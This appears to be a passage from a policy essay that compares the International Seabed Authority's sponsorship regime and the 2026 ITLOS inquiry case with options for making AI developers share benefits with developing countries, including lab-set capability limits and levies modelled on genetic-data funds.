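*Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), the text of the ITLOS order in the Nauru case, sets out the questions that the commission sent in March 2026. The commission asked whether the subsidiary had done anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate part of the Area outside the Convention, whether it had acted against its own exclusive rights, and whether it had passed exploration data to anyone outside its contract. The last question is awkward for the company because,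 if the American application relies on surveys that the Nauru subsidiary carried out under its contract, the Authority's own system helped to produce the evidence for a claim made outside that system.

The two subsidiaries sued the Authority in June, in the first disputes between opposing parties that the Chamber had heard. They asked the Chamber to suspend the inquiry and to stop the Authority from issuing or using any findings until the final judgment. On 18 July the judges unanimously declined both requests but ordered the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and allow reasonable time for answers, according to ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026).

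In *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, Antsygina considers this a lasting gain for every contractor, because a court can now review how the Authority treats them. The Chamber left it to the Authority to judge whether a company has broken its contract. It also observed that a contractor has no title of its own to the minerals and that its rights come entirely from the Convention's system.

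The main question is still open. Company law treats two subsidiaries of the same parent as separate, so the Authority may have to show that the Nauru and Tonga companies took part in what their American sister company did. Judge Kittichaisaree suggested that the final judgment could consider whether the arrangement evaded the treaty. American chip rules face a similar problem with the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

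The company plainly still wanted its contract with the Authority. In late June the Chamber's president told both sides not to do anything that might undermine the coming order. In response, the Authority suspended work on the Nauru subsidiary's request to extend its contract, which was due to expire on 22 July. The subsidiary's lawyers had gone to court to stop the Authority from acting, but they now asked the Chamber to confirm that the Authority could go ahead with the extension. The Council granted another five years. Tonga's contract expires on 11 January 2027.

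### Did the small states gain leverage?

Sponsorship gave Nauru legal standing that few countries of its size have in any industry. It could start the two-year clock and speak in court. When the Authority asked the Chamber to withdraw Nauru's invitation to the July hearing, the Chamber refused, holding that a sponsoring state may take part even at that early stage. Aingimea, by then vice-president, spoke for the country, which the tribunal's documents call Naoero. But both times, Nauru used its standing in a way that suited the company.

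Nauru has much less leverage over the company. A sponsor can withdraw, but the company then has up to six months to find another, and other developing countries might want the business. Suppose a contract with the Authority is worth 100 to the company, and moving to a new sponsor would cost it 10. Nauru can then charge at most 10 more than the lowest-priced alternative sponsor. If all the possible sponsors agreed on the same terms, the company would gain nothing by moving, and together they could charge nearly the full 100.

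An American permit changes that second figure. If the permit is worth 80 to the company, perhaps because some countries would refuse the metal, even a united group of sponsors could ask for no more than 20. Competition among small states already limited what each could earn, and the American route now also limits what they could gain by cooperating.

Nauru's earnings from sponsorship are hard to establish because the agreements are confidential. Roland Holst thinks they are unlikely to be large. The European Union paid for work to help Pacific states draft their seabed laws, which indirectly helped a Canadian company obtain a sponsor that met its obligations. Nauru had few better options. Foreign companies stripped most of the island for phosphate in colonial times, and it has since tried to earn money as a tax haven and by housing asylum seekers for Australia.

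On balance, sponsorship was more useful to the company, which needed a state's backing, than to the state as a source of leverage. A stricter check on who controlled the company might have changed this by requiring Canada to sponsor it as well.

### How AI developers differ

The law of an AI developer's home country already secures its property, and no treaty requires another government to sponsor it. A small country therefore cannot offer AI developers the sponsorship that Nauru and Tonga could offer seabed miners.

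The developer's main asset is also information, kept inside its own systems. Satellites can see a mining ship, which works in one place for months, but they cannot show what a new model can do. Outsiders can test released models, but the leading developers also have stronger unreleased ones, which their own staff know best. Governments that want to write safety rules therefore have to get many of the facts from the companies they mean to regulate.

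Developers can also withdraw access on their own. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling its services to majority-Chinese-owned companies, wherever they are based. This was Anthropic's own commercial and security policy, and an affected firm in Singapore or Nairobi had no government body to appeal to.

Finally, AI companies already have sales to share, which the mining companies of 1982 did not. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said its annualized revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025. A levy would cost OpenAI money from the first year, so it would probably resist much harder than a company that had yet to open a mine.

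Despite these differences, AI developers do deal directly with developing countries. In February 2026 Anthropic and Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding on health, education and public services. It gives Rwandan government developers access to Anthropic's models, along with training and usage credits. Rwanda is probably already getting more practical benefit from this than Nauru has had from sponsorship. But such memoranda rarely create enforceable duties, and Anthropic would lose little if this one ended. Rwanda's main source of leverage is that other developers would like the same relationship.

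### An agreement among laboratories

Companies could also agree on limits without waiting for a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI laboratories do so, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The laboratories would limit how far AI may exceed human ability and revise those limits over time. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit.

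The suggested measure is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the actual next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of ten, and lower is better. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to work on the idea. But he argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

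The mining consortia made a comparable arrangement when they divided up the best nodule fields. They then needed help from governments, because a private contract could not bind a rival that had not signed it. The laboratories would have the same problem with a Chinese developer that stayed out of their agreement. They may also need government approval at home, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

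Developing countries would gain from such limits if they worked, but would have little influence over where the limits were set, because no laboratory needs their consent. They could still make useful requests, for example that a company publish the results each time it claims its safeguards are adequate, so that their own regulators can read them.

### Can home governments make companies comply?

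The usual reply to the objection is that companies are subject to the law of the country where they work, which makes AI developers look easier to control than seabed miners. A mining company works on the high seas and can choose among sponsors, and its nationality can change. GAO noted, for example, that control of the Kennecott Group passed to a British company, BP, which owned a majority of the American oil company that bought Kennecott. A leading AI developer depends on staff, data centres and a supply of chips that are hard to move. It could copy its models to another country within hours, but to train the next one there it would need chips that Washington licenses.

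Governments have put pressure on AI developers in 2026, with mixed results. In February the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department labelled the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic went to court, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures.

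In early December, the National Security Agency asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report. The companies' joint statement of 5 December announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards. The agency could only request a pause, but Congress could require one by law.

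So the leading states can control their AI companies, at least when they pass laws, but they may not want to do so for developing countries. In both disputes the American government was pursuing its own security, and no foreign country's access was at stake. In 1976 Kissinger was ready to offer the Enterprise money and technology because the United States wanted a treaty on navigation. Developing countries would need to offer the American or Chinese government something of comparable value before it would confront its own companies on their behalf.

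Developing countries would also have to make the bargain last. The mining companies had a second chance to argue their case in 1981 because the United States had not yet signed. AI companies are far larger than the mining consortia were, and they would have the same opportunity between the end of a negotiation and a vote in the Senate. Benefits delivered on signature, such as a prepaid supply of computing time, would be safer than a promise of legislation.

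### Charging companies for genetic data

Governments have already tried to make companies pay for information that anyone can copy. Plants, animals and microbes contain genes that are useful in medicines, crops and cosmetics. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a country can require anyone who collects a sample on its territory to get its consent and share the benefits. But once scientists publish the genetic sequence in an open database, a company can use it without visiting the country or asking its government.

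In 2024, members of that convention decided to ask whole industries to pay instead of tracing each sequence back to its source. Through the Cali Fund, which opened in February 2025, they invite companies above a certain size in fields that rely on genetic data to contribute 1 per cent of their profits or 0.1 per cent of their revenue. These fields include AI services that use such data. At least half of the money is meant for Indigenous peoples and local communities.

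Payment is voluntary. The first contribution, $1,000 from a British start-up called TierraViva AI, came in November 2025, nine months after the fund opened. Supporters had talked of raising up to $1 billion a year. The United States, home to many of the largest companies in these fields, has never joined the convention, so even if payment had been made compulsory, the US government would not have been obliged to make them pay.

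The high seas biodiversity agreement, which entered into force in January 2026, makes states responsible for sharing the benefits of genetic material from international waters and of the data that scientists derive from it. Developing countries wanted to treat the material as common heritage, while many richer ones preferred the freedom of the high seas. Roland Holst notes that the final text mentions both, but includes common heritage only as a guiding principle.

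Developed countries that join must pay into a special fund each year an amount equal to half their contribution to the agreement's budget. A country covering 10 per cent of a $10 million budget would pay $1 million towards the budget and another $500,000 into the fund. These payments continue until the members agree on a permanent system, which might take a percentage of sales from commercial products. The sums will be small, and nothing is due until the members adopt a budget, but the payments do not depend on companies' goodwill or on proof of which gene led to which product.

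A payment rule for AI would face the same choice. A developer with sales of $20 billion a year would owe $20 million at the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 per cent, or $1 billion at the 5 per cent that the 1982 text would have charged a new seabed mine. Neither rate guarantees any money if payment is optional. Requiring states to pay would be more reliable, but the money would come from the leading states' own budgets unless they passed the cost on to their companies. The United States has also joined neither of the agreements on genetic data.
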